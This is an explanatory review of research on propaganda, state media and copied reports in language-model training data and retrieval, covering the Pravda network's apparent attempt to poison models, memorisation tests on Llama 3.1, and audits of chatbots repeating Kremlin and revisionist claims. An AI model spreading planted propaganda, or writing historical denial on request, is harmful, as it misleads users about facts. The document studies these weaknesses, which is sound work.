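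This supports the theory, since a health ministry has more influence on a model when it is the main source in its language. But even the higher figure is low, so parents who asked about these doses in their own language would usually have been told the wrong age for their country. The dominant institution in the training data was probably the American health system, whose advice was not meant for parents in Japan or Croatia.

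### How much state media is in web corpora

Waight and colleagues searched one corpus in one language, while Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media around the world. They extracted every page from the websites of outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, that appeared in FineWeb, a family of public corpora made from Common Crawl. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are repeats, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can appear many times.

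The database also rates how far a government controls each outlet. Li and colleagues used its seven ratings to sort the outlets into two groups, controlled (such as Russia's RT) and independent (such as the BBC). Controlled outlets' share of English pages from state media rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

State media as a whole made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these totals by the controlled and independent shares of state media gives a rise from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages for controlled outlets, and a fall from about 0.22% to 0.01% for independent ones. The number of controlled pages more than doubled around 2016, but the sharpest change came in late 2024, when independent pages fell several-fold and controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this change to publishers that told crawlers not to copy their sites.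 Public broadcasters had their own reasons for opting out, but the effect on the corpus resembles censorship because it removed text that might have contradicted the controlled outlets.

The labels need some caution because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. The controlled share still rises with the 2022 ratings, from 33% to 82%. The largest change in the labels came in 2025, when the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. As a result, 58.3% of the 15.7 million American pages count as controlled, or about 9 million, which is more than the 8.26 million from Russia. The American total includes articles that journalists wrote when the agency was still rated independent.

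State media are much more prominent in some smaller languages:

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The high shares in Māori and Norwegian Nynorsk come from independent public broadcasters, whose articles are probably among the better text available in those languages, so a high share is not always a bad sign. The figures also combine outlets from all governments, so the Uyghur total may include American-funded Radio Free Asia as well as Chinese outlets.

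For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of 0.2%, far below Waight and colleagues' 1.64%. The main reason is probably that Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues also found the text elsewhere. If 12.2% of the 1.64% came from known government and news sites, those sites supplied about 0.2% of the corpus, which matches Li and colleagues' figure. The match may be luck, since the corpora and lists of sites differ, but it suggests that counting by web address could miss most state-coordinated text in other languages too.

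The amount of text also differs between opposing governments. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian-controlled outlets with only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied at least 95% of the factual statements. One such statement was that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia had annexed it. The two sides' amounts of coverage were much closer in Russian and Ukrainian. Models also learn from many other English sources on Crimea, so these figures don't show what a model would answer.

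### State media in search results

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves state media while answering. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, using 720 questions in the languages of the countries that claim them. In one version, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media. In another, the search covered state media from all the claimants.

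When the models were given only one country's media, their answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest when the articles were in English and written for foreigners. Li and colleagues suggest that such articles may be more slanted, that models may give more weight to English text, or both. The models' answers were more consistent across languages when they drew on sources from all sides.

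The study also reports that state media made answers less factual. Compared with no retrieval, accuracy fell in 8 of 16 settings, stayed the same in 6 and rose in 2. But answers counted as correct if they agreed with Wikipedia, which is a debatable standard for territorial disputes. Given that standard, it is not very surprising that retrieval from Wikipedia raised accuracy in 7 of 8 settings. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old, and Li and colleagues leave tests of newer ones to later work.

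### The search for the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles with the help of AI. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. If so, the network is deliberate poisoning, but the search for its articles also found older text that people had written for human readers.

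The network's English-language site had 37 articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab predicts that this will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the evidence for this prediction is weak. Even if a single crawl contained all 40,000 articles, they would make up 0.002% of its roughly 2 billion pages. They could have more effect on subjects that few others write about, and in languages with little text. Pages in a crawl may also be filtered out before training, which is why Graf and colleagues developed HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and filtering.

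DFRLab tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had memorised articles by entering the opening of each one and checking whether the model continued it. The researchers couldn't test the Pravda network this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared. But the model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article that repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.

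The same test failed for articles from two other campaigns. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but the model could not continue any of the articles that DFRLab tried. DFRLab takes this to show that Meta's data did not include everything in the crawl. It may be right, but models memorise only a small part of their training data, so a failed test is only weak evidence that the text was missing. The explanation is clearer for Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media under other names. Its article pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive saved the pages without the articles, an effect the operation apparently did not intend.

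### Political leaning in open corpora

Partisan text is harder to trace than state media because party supporters and independent writers often make the same arguments. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the text's political leaning rather than its source. The study sampled English documents from the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

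On average, about 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by ratios of about 1.7 to 2.6. The post-training data contained less political text, but its ratios were higher, at 4.5 and 6.3. The documents' positions on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

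This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each correlation rests on only eight issues. The pretraining corpora were also so similar (their average correlation was 0.96) that a model would probably have matched another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they found an association, not a cause. The study also can't be used to estimate how much text political campaigns produced, because a party's leaflet and a private blog post can have the same political leaning.

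### Advertising and press releases

DFRLab's search found a few examples from commercial campaigns. Common Crawl could save the press releases on the Glassbridge sites because, unlike the rest of the sites' content, they loaded without scripts. Llama 3.1 405B reproduced almost all of a release from China Global Television Network, a state broadcaster, that promoted a documentary on the Iraq War. It also gave the correct phone numbers and addresses of public relations firms from their announcements. These examples show that press releases can pass through a large developer's filters and be memorized by a model, but not how common they are or whether they change what a model says about the companies that pay for them.

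None of these corpus studies counted press releases or advertisements. The matching method of Waight and colleagues should work well for press releases, since distribution services keep dated archives that usually name the client. A researcher could match those archives against a corpus and then repeat the training experiment with releases in place of scripted news. Advertising slogans would need another method, because a search for shared five-word sequences could not find a four-word slogan like "The ultimate driving machine" on its own.

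## What current models say about propaganda and historical myths

A corpus search can show what a model might have learned, but post-training and, often, web search also affect the answers users get. Researchers have therefore questioned assistants directly. These tests mostly measure memory when the questions are about older history and retrieval when they are about recent claims.

### Official versions of history

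Governments have often published false accounts of their own past. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests how readily models repeat such accounts. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, most of them from the twentieth century. For each event, it pairs a short account based on mainstream scholarship with one that a government or ideological movement promoted. In 1957, for example, a waste tank exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, spread radiation across the Urals and forced villages to evacuate. Soviet officials either said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

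The researchers turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five mid-sized models answered all 5,500 prompts. The paper describes no web search, so the answers should mainly reflect what the models learned in training. Three other models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account than to the revisionist version. The table gives the share of answers that were not, first for neutral requests and then for requests that pushed for the revisionist version.

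| Model | Neutral request | Revisionist request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The figures for neutral requests overstate how often the models repeated propaganda. When the judges graded the failed answers in more detail, they found that only 0.8% to 4.2% presented the revisionist account as the truth. Even for Mistral-7B, the worst of the five, that is about 1.3% of all its answers. Some failures had nothing to do with propaganda. For example, one prompt asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, and the model's label described a dam burst that never happened.

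The most common failure was to mention an event but soften or leave out the worst of it. This accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failed answers. Ortu and colleagues give the example of a model describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". Such an answer may contain no false statement, so a reader who doesn't already know the history has little reason to doubt it.

Some of these omissions may reflect a lack of space. Results were among the worst for social media posts (limited to 280 characters) and museum labels (about 80 words), and among the best for textbook chapters. But results were also poor for commemorative speeches of 350 to 400 words, so the purpose of a text seems to matter too. Models have presumably learned from speeches written by people what to leave out of a memorial speech.

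The models also did worse on countries that English-language writers have covered less. They failed on 38.4% of requests about Guinea, which has 50 events in the dataset, compared with 12.2% for Russia and the Soviet Union and 11.4% for Germany. This fits the research on frequency and recall, since far more people have written about Nazi and Stalinist crimes than about Guinea under President Ahmed Sékou Touré. The dataset may also be less reliable for Guinea. One entry dates the country's Cultural Revolution to 1960 in its title but to 1968 in its factual account. No professional historians helped to write or check the dataset's accounts.

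The exact percentages depend heavily on the judges. One judge failed 8.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failed 28.2%. In a check of 30 answers, the majority verdict of the three judges matched that of five human raters 86.2% of the time, so the judges' error rate may be as large as the lowest failure rates in the table. The order of the models is more reliable, because all three judges rated Grok-3-mini best and Mistral-7B worst.

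The revisionist requests told the model which side to take, such as by asking it to defend a country against "false accusations". Ortu and colleagues call the sharp rise a systemic failure. The rise means that anyone who wants a polished piece of historical denial can easily get one from these models. But it measures instruction-following rather than model belief, since a model can write a speech denying a famine and still describe the famine correctly when someone asks a plain question. The prompts may also have supplied some of the content, since the program that generated them had the revisionist account to work from.

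### Models that have read only old text

A few researchers have trained models only on text published before a certain date. Their training data is an extreme case of a corpus without later corrections.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small models trained on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals. Kocur prompted the two larger models with a phrase typical of the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The model with 107 million parameters wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure in the antisemitic writing of the time. The model with 349 million parameters imitated a demographic report and invented its statistics, which included 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

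That prompt strongly encouraged prejudice, so Kocur also collected 2,577 of the larger model's continuations of passages that named no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12.4% of the continuations (320) mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, which would be about 1% of all 2,577, though an estimate based on three cases is very rough. Automatic judging would not have settled the matter, because when five current language models judged an earlier version of the flagged set, the highest rate was 6.3 times the lowest.

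A larger English model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, warn that it reflects "one possible 1913 worldview" and may produce offensive text. They tested its abilities and its knowledge of events, but not its prejudices. They also found it hard to keep later text out of the training data. The model had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because the library catalogue dated every volume of a long-running series to the year the series began.

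Neither project tested whether its models repeat advertising or government promotion from the period. The Polish corpus runs through the First World War, so someone could use the models trained on it to test for wartime propaganda.

When a corpus contains nothing on a subject, a model can still answer fluently with the nearest thing in its training text. Kocur's largest model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one. A current model could do the same with a claim that only its promoters have written about, but the nearest text would then be the propaganda itself.

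The results do not transfer directly to commercial models, which were trained on later historians as well as the old newspapers and then went through post-training. But these models can still reproduce the older material when the prompt resembles it. Kocur tested this with Bielik, a modern Polish model, by counting how often it used the modern form of a common word ending. When the prompt only described a newspaper from 1905, Bielik used the modern form about 97% of the time, much as it did without the description. When the prompt included four real passages in the old spelling, the share fell to about 45%.

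The process that affects spelling could plausibly affect prejudice too, which matters much more. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as specific kinds of writer from 1831 to 1930, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. Commercial models wrote more convincing answers than models trained only on old text, though none was fully convincing. A commercial model can therefore imitate a period without having its outlook by default. If a user asks for an 1890 editorial about a group of people, the answer may include the prejudices of 1890, but a plain question about the same group should lead the model to draw on later writing as well.

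### The dispute over Russian claims

Most audits of current propaganda have concerned Russia, and their results look contradictory. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by filling the web with text for them to learn from or retrieve.

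A month later, Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five asked about details that closely matched stories on Pravda sites and were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. To allow for randomness, they entered every prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

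Of those 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the prompts about obscure details. The prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If someone asks about a supposed biological laboratory in Armenia and the search finds only Pravda pages, the chatbot has little else to cite. The researchers recommend that news organisations fill such gaps and that search engines warn about them.

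This explains well where the citations appeared, but it does not rule out deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts. However, planted text should also have the most effect where there are few denials to outnumber it, so both explanations predict the same pattern. An article on Ridl, a site about Russian affairs, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, since false stories do well on obscure topics until they attract enough attention for someone to rebut them.

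Only four of the 21 false answers used a link to the Pravda network to support the claim. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini may have relied on other websites or on what it learned in training, or it may have guessed. Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots made the same mistakes on the same prompts.

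### Newer and larger audits

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. One of the questions that assumed a false story asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots pointed out the mistake. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

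To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Anything less counted as a failure, even if it included a useful warning. Meta AI, for instance, treated a fake video as a real report by the French magazine *Le Point* that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. It seems right to count this as a failure, since many readers would have stopped before the warning.

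NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all. By these standards, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The short AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than either, though Google's debunked most of the stories and Bing's fewer than half. People who want to check a suspicious story may therefore do better with a chatbot that can search than with a page of links.

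By far the largest audit is Greene and Shapiro (2026), *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in December in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It used 6,000 automatically written questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models, about three per question from each model. Less than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

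The researchers also measured whether a model presented the Kremlin's view without correcting it and whether it cited Kremlin-linked sites. When models gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. No model did best on every measure, so a company could choose the one on which its own model looks best. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

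### Why the figures differ

The headline figures measure different things, as the table shows. The table also includes an October 2025 audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation.

| Audit | Questions | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% |
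| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, mostly on obscure claims | Answers that supported a false claim | 5% |
| ISD | Questions in several European languages | Answers that cited Russian state-linked sources | almost 18% |
| NPR | 30 questions on recent false stories | Answers that did not clearly debunk the story | about 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Answers that agreed with Kremlin narratives | under 10% |

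A chatbot can cite a source without agreeing with it. It may cite RT to report what the Russian government said, or link to a Pravda page to reject its claim. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim treated them as one side of "conflicting reports". Those answers still gave the sites credibility they had not earned.

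The choice of questions can also change an audit's result, even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose a chatbot repeats 30% of obscure false claims but only 2% of famous ones (the numbers are made up). An audit with nine obscure claims for every famous one would report a rate of 27.2%. With the proportions reversed, it would report 4.8%. Both figures would be correct for the questions used, but neither would show how often ordinary users see propaganda, because that depends on what they ask.

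The way earlier researchers chose their questions explains their higher figures better than the small scale of their studies, which Greene and Shapiro mainly blame. Greene and Shapiro's preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), criticises earlier researchers for choosing questions by opaque methods. If an auditor looks for questions that are likely to cause failures, the failure rate will be high. Small samples make results less precise, but they don't push them upwards, and Alyukov and colleagues got the lowest figure with only 13 prompts.

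Even so, question choice can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues asked five of NewsGuard's questions, which produced 160 of their 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those questions, the failure rate on them would have been only 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the remaining questions in NewsGuard's set, the chatbots it tested and its rules for marking answers. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor those rules, and it didn't separate answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

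Google made a similar objection to NPR's test, calling the questions "rare" and unlike normal use. This is a fair reason not to treat the 25% as a rate for all users, but a weaker reason to ignore the failures, because someone who has just seen a video about Ukrainian soldiers in France may well ask this kind of question. Greene and Shapiro's method handles the problem better by reporting propaganda-based and ordinary questions separately.

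### Memory or search?

These audits provide little evidence about whether pretraining has led models to treat Russian claims as true. All six chatbots in NPR's test could search the web. The false stories were between a few days and seven months old, so most were probably too recent for the models to have learned in training. NewsGuard had also investigated all 15 stories, and chatbots might do worse on stories that nobody has investigated.

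Retrieval can correct errors in a model's memory or introduce new ones. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about false stories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said chatbots had found and translated the debunks. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots became more likely to spread falsehoods about breaking news as they gained web search and stopped declining to answer. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have caused the failures, or Claude may have cited them because it could find nothing better.

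NPR also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. If so, debunking pages probably do more good than harm in a corpus, even though they repeat the claims they correct.

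The best direct evidence that a model learned Kremlin text in training is still DFRLab's test of Llama 3.1, in which the model continued an RT article about American biological laboratories almost word for word. But a model that can recite an article will not necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks whether the laboratories exist. To tell whether an answer comes from training or from web search, an auditor could ask each model the same questions with search on and off. Older claims would be the most useful for this, because both the claim and its correction could have been in the training data.

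### What is harder to test

Current models will probably reject the myth that eating carrots gives people exceptional night vision, since so many pages correct it. The unproven claim that British officials invented the myth to fool the Germans is a harder test, because many of the same pages repeat it as fact. A model could therefore pass an audit by correcting the myth and still repeat the claim about its origin.

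Slant is even harder to detect, because an answer can favour one side without containing a false claim. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026), a study of answers about the war in Ukraine, examined features such as narrative framing, emotional manipulation and the choice of place names. Each model had its own leaning, which stayed stable across prompts but did not show up in standard tests of factual accuracy. The omissions in HistoricalMisinfo are similarly hard to detect, because a judge needs an account of what the answer should have included, and someone has to decide which facts are essential.

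An audit in one language can also miss problems in another. NPR asked its questions only in English. When NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on false claims that favoured China, eight of the chatbots were more likely to repeat the claims in Mandarin than in English. This fits the language gap that Waight and colleagues found in answers about politics.

All of these audits concern claims by governments and political movements, so their results don't show how models handle industry campaigns. *TruthfulQA* includes some advertising slogans, but these are easy to mark because the correct answer is that opinions differ. The science on glyphosate's safety is still disputed, so an auditor could not simply mark a model's conclusion right or wrong. The auditor could instead ask for the evidence that Roundup is safe, and check whether the model cites the retracted glyphosate review and mentions that Monsanto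 employees helped to write it.

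## Counting copied reports as independent evidence

A chatbot that searches the web for a claim may find ten pages that support it. How much they should raise anyone's confidence in it depends on how their authors got their information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this can matter.

### What ten reports are worth

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone reports it. Then a witness reports it. She had a 60% chance of reporting it if it was true and a 30% chance if it was false, so the likelihood ratio of her report, *L*, is 60/30 = 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, *O*, by this ratio, which gives new odds of 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%.

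If ten such witnesses gathered their information separately, each report doubles the odds:

*O* × *L*ⁿ = (1/9) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 114

Odds of 114 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 99%. But if one witness made the report and nine websites copied it, the odds are *O* × *L* = 2/9, and the probability stays at 18%.

Each report counts only for the evidence it adds to earlier ones, so unchecked copies don't change the probability that the claim is true. A website that copies everything it finds would have published the claim whether or not it was true, so its copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. If an editor checks stories first and would reprint 90% of true reports but only 60% of false ones, his decision to reprint has a ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability from 18% to 25%. The European regulators who went back to the raw data on glyphosate added evidence in this way, while the agencies that only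 cited the ghostwritten review did not.

Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two journalists at the same press conference may hear the same false statement, but each can also catch the other's mistakes. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. They are worth three if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the correlation between their being right is 0.3, and 1.27 if it is 0.6. Starting from even odds, the probability that the reported claim is true rises to 87% if the three reports are independent, 74% at a correlation of 0.3, and 65% if two of them are copies of the third.

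Philosophers disagree about how much the sheer number of people who believe something should count, but this arithmetic applies whichever side is right.

### When a campaign explains why a claim is common

So far the original witness has been informative, but the sponsor of a campaign may not be. Britain's wartime government wanted people to eat surplus carrots, so it had a reason to praise them whatever the evidence about eyesight. If a sponsor would make a statement whether or not it was true, *L* is close to 1 and even the first report adds almost no evidence. Removing duplicates reduces *L*ⁿ to *L*, but it can't correct an *L* that someone has set too high.

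The same reasoning applies to how common a claim is. Suppose that, without any campaign, 60% of true claims and 6% of false ones become common on the web (all the numbers are made up). Being common then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability that a claim is true from 10% to 53%. Now suppose a ministry promotes the claim, and its campaigns make 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones common. The ratio falls to 1.06, and the probability rises only from 10% to 10.5%.

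This leaves out one thing, which is that sponsors may be more likely to campaign for true claims than for false ones, or less likely. If *M* means that someone mounts a campaign and *K* means that the claim becomes common, the full calculation is:

new odds = *O* × [*P*(*M* | true) / *P*(*M* | false)] × [*P*(*K* | *M*, true) / *P*(*K* | *M*, false)]

The first bracket measures what the campaign's existence adds, and the second measures what the claim's popularity adds once a campaign exists. The table applies the formula to three sponsors, again using prior odds of 1 to 9 and a value of 1.06 for the second bracket.

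| Sponsor | Chance of a campaign if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry that would campaign either way | 50% | 50% | 10.5% |
| A health authority that usually waits for good trials | 60% | 10% | 41% |
| A company that mostly campaigns when its product is under suspicion | 30% | 60% | 5.5% |

An official campaign can therefore make a vaccination schedule more credible, even though the campaign is also the reason so many pages repeat it. These probabilities would be hard to estimate for a real campaign, and people who trust the sponsor will choose different ones from people who don't.

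Often nobody knows whether there was a campaign. If a campaign is 50% likely whether or not the claim is true, a true claim becomes common 77.5% of the time and a false one 48% of the time. The ratio is 1.6, so seeing that the claim is common raises the probability that it is true from 10% to only 15%. Even an unconfirmed suspicion of a campaign therefore removes most of the value of counting pages.

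A promoted claim may still be true. In the ministry's case, learning of the campaign returns the claim's probability to roughly what it was before anyone counted pages, and other evidence is needed to decide whether it is true.

### Finding copies through shared mistakes

Web pages often give no source for their claims, so anyone who wants to discount copies has to infer which pages copied. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes an algorithm that infers copying from shared mistakes. Similarly, two pupils who make the same odd mistake in an exam have probably copied, while a shared right answer may only mean that both knew it. Many online accounts of the KGB's AIDS campaign share the wrong codename "Infektion", which shows that they go back to one former Stasi officer.

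In a small example with made-up numbers, several websites answer the same list of questions, each of which has one true answer and ten possible false ones. An independent site is wrong 20% of the time and is equally likely to give any of the false answers, so it gives each one 2% of the time. A site that copies takes 80% of its answers from another site and finds the rest itself.

For one question, two independent sites both give the true answer with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the same false answer with a probability of 10 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.004. The algorithm compares these probabilities with those expected if one site copies from the other.

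| The two sites give | If they are independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40.2 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

A shared false answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one. Suppose any two sites have a 20% chance of being linked by copying, or odds of 1 to 4, and each shared true answer multiplies those odds by 1.2 and each shared false answer by 40.2. If two sites agree on five true answers, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.62, a probability of 38%. If they agree on three true answers and two false ones, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2³ × 40.2² ≈ 698, and copying is almost certain.

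Next, the algorithm counts votes for each answer. The first site counts as one vote. Each later site adds a fraction of a vote equal to the probability that it got the answer independently. If three sites are almost certain to have copied from one another, they count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 votes instead of three.

The algorithm needs the true answers to identify mistakes, but those answers are also what it is meant to find, so it works in rounds. It starts with rough copying probabilities and chooses the answers with the most votes after discounting likely copies. It then uses those answers to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the chosen answers stop changing.

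Dong and colleagues illustrate the rounds with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five researchers, the second about three, and the third about two. The fourth and fifth copy the third, and the fifth adds another mistake. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

In the first round the algorithm also assigns an 87% probability that one of the two better sources copied the other, because they agree on three employers. It still chooses the correct employer for a researcher named Halevy, by 1.30 votes to 1.24. In the second round it treats the two sources' shared answers as true, and the probability of copying between them falls to 18%. Halevy's correct employer now leads by 1.85 votes to 1.25. The algorithm ends with four correct employers out of five. For the remaining researcher, the two better sources disagree,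 so each of their answers gets one vote and the copied mistake wins with about 1.25. A fuller version, which also gives more weight to sources that have been right about other questions, corrects this error.

The same three researchers tested later versions on real data in *Data Fusion* (2015). They used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote found the right authors for 71% of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy raised it to 87%. A simple vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for just 58%, so being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy, at least among these bookshops.

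Propaganda would be harder to handle than book listings. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method fails when sites copy from a good source, because they share few mistakes. A state newspaper that is accurate about everything except politics could be such a source. If a campaign supplies most of the pages on a subject, the algorithm may also accept the campaign's claim as true in the first round. It would then treat the shared falsehood as a shared truth and miss the copying. The algorithm also needs many comparable answers from each source, such as a list of authors for every book, while a typical web page makes a few claims in ordinary prose.

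### How models respond to reprints

News articles are useful for studying copied prose because newspapers legitimately reprint so much. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets for near-copies. They used a program to link articles from different outlets that shared most of their five-word sequences. It linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to at least one near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and so left out many of the matching articles.

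The researchers then sorted 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match. They attributed 52 to news agencies, 40 to newspapers with the same owner, 22 to other syndicated material and 8 to press releases. Most of the other pairs were errors, such as two login pages with the same text. Press releases were a small part of the total, but the program could only find releases that newspapers had reprinted almost word for word.

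The main experiment tested whether language models treat reprints as confirmation. The researchers invented people and claims about them, so the models could not already know the answers. They showed each model one or more reports from invented news outlets and asked whether the claim was true or false. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reports in different words | Three reprints with a note that they share one source |
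|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were much more likely to accept a false claim after three identical reports than after one. The increases for the Gemini models were too small to rule out chance, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every false claim after one report. The models accepted true claims about the invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the reports made them accept more claims without helping them tell which were true.

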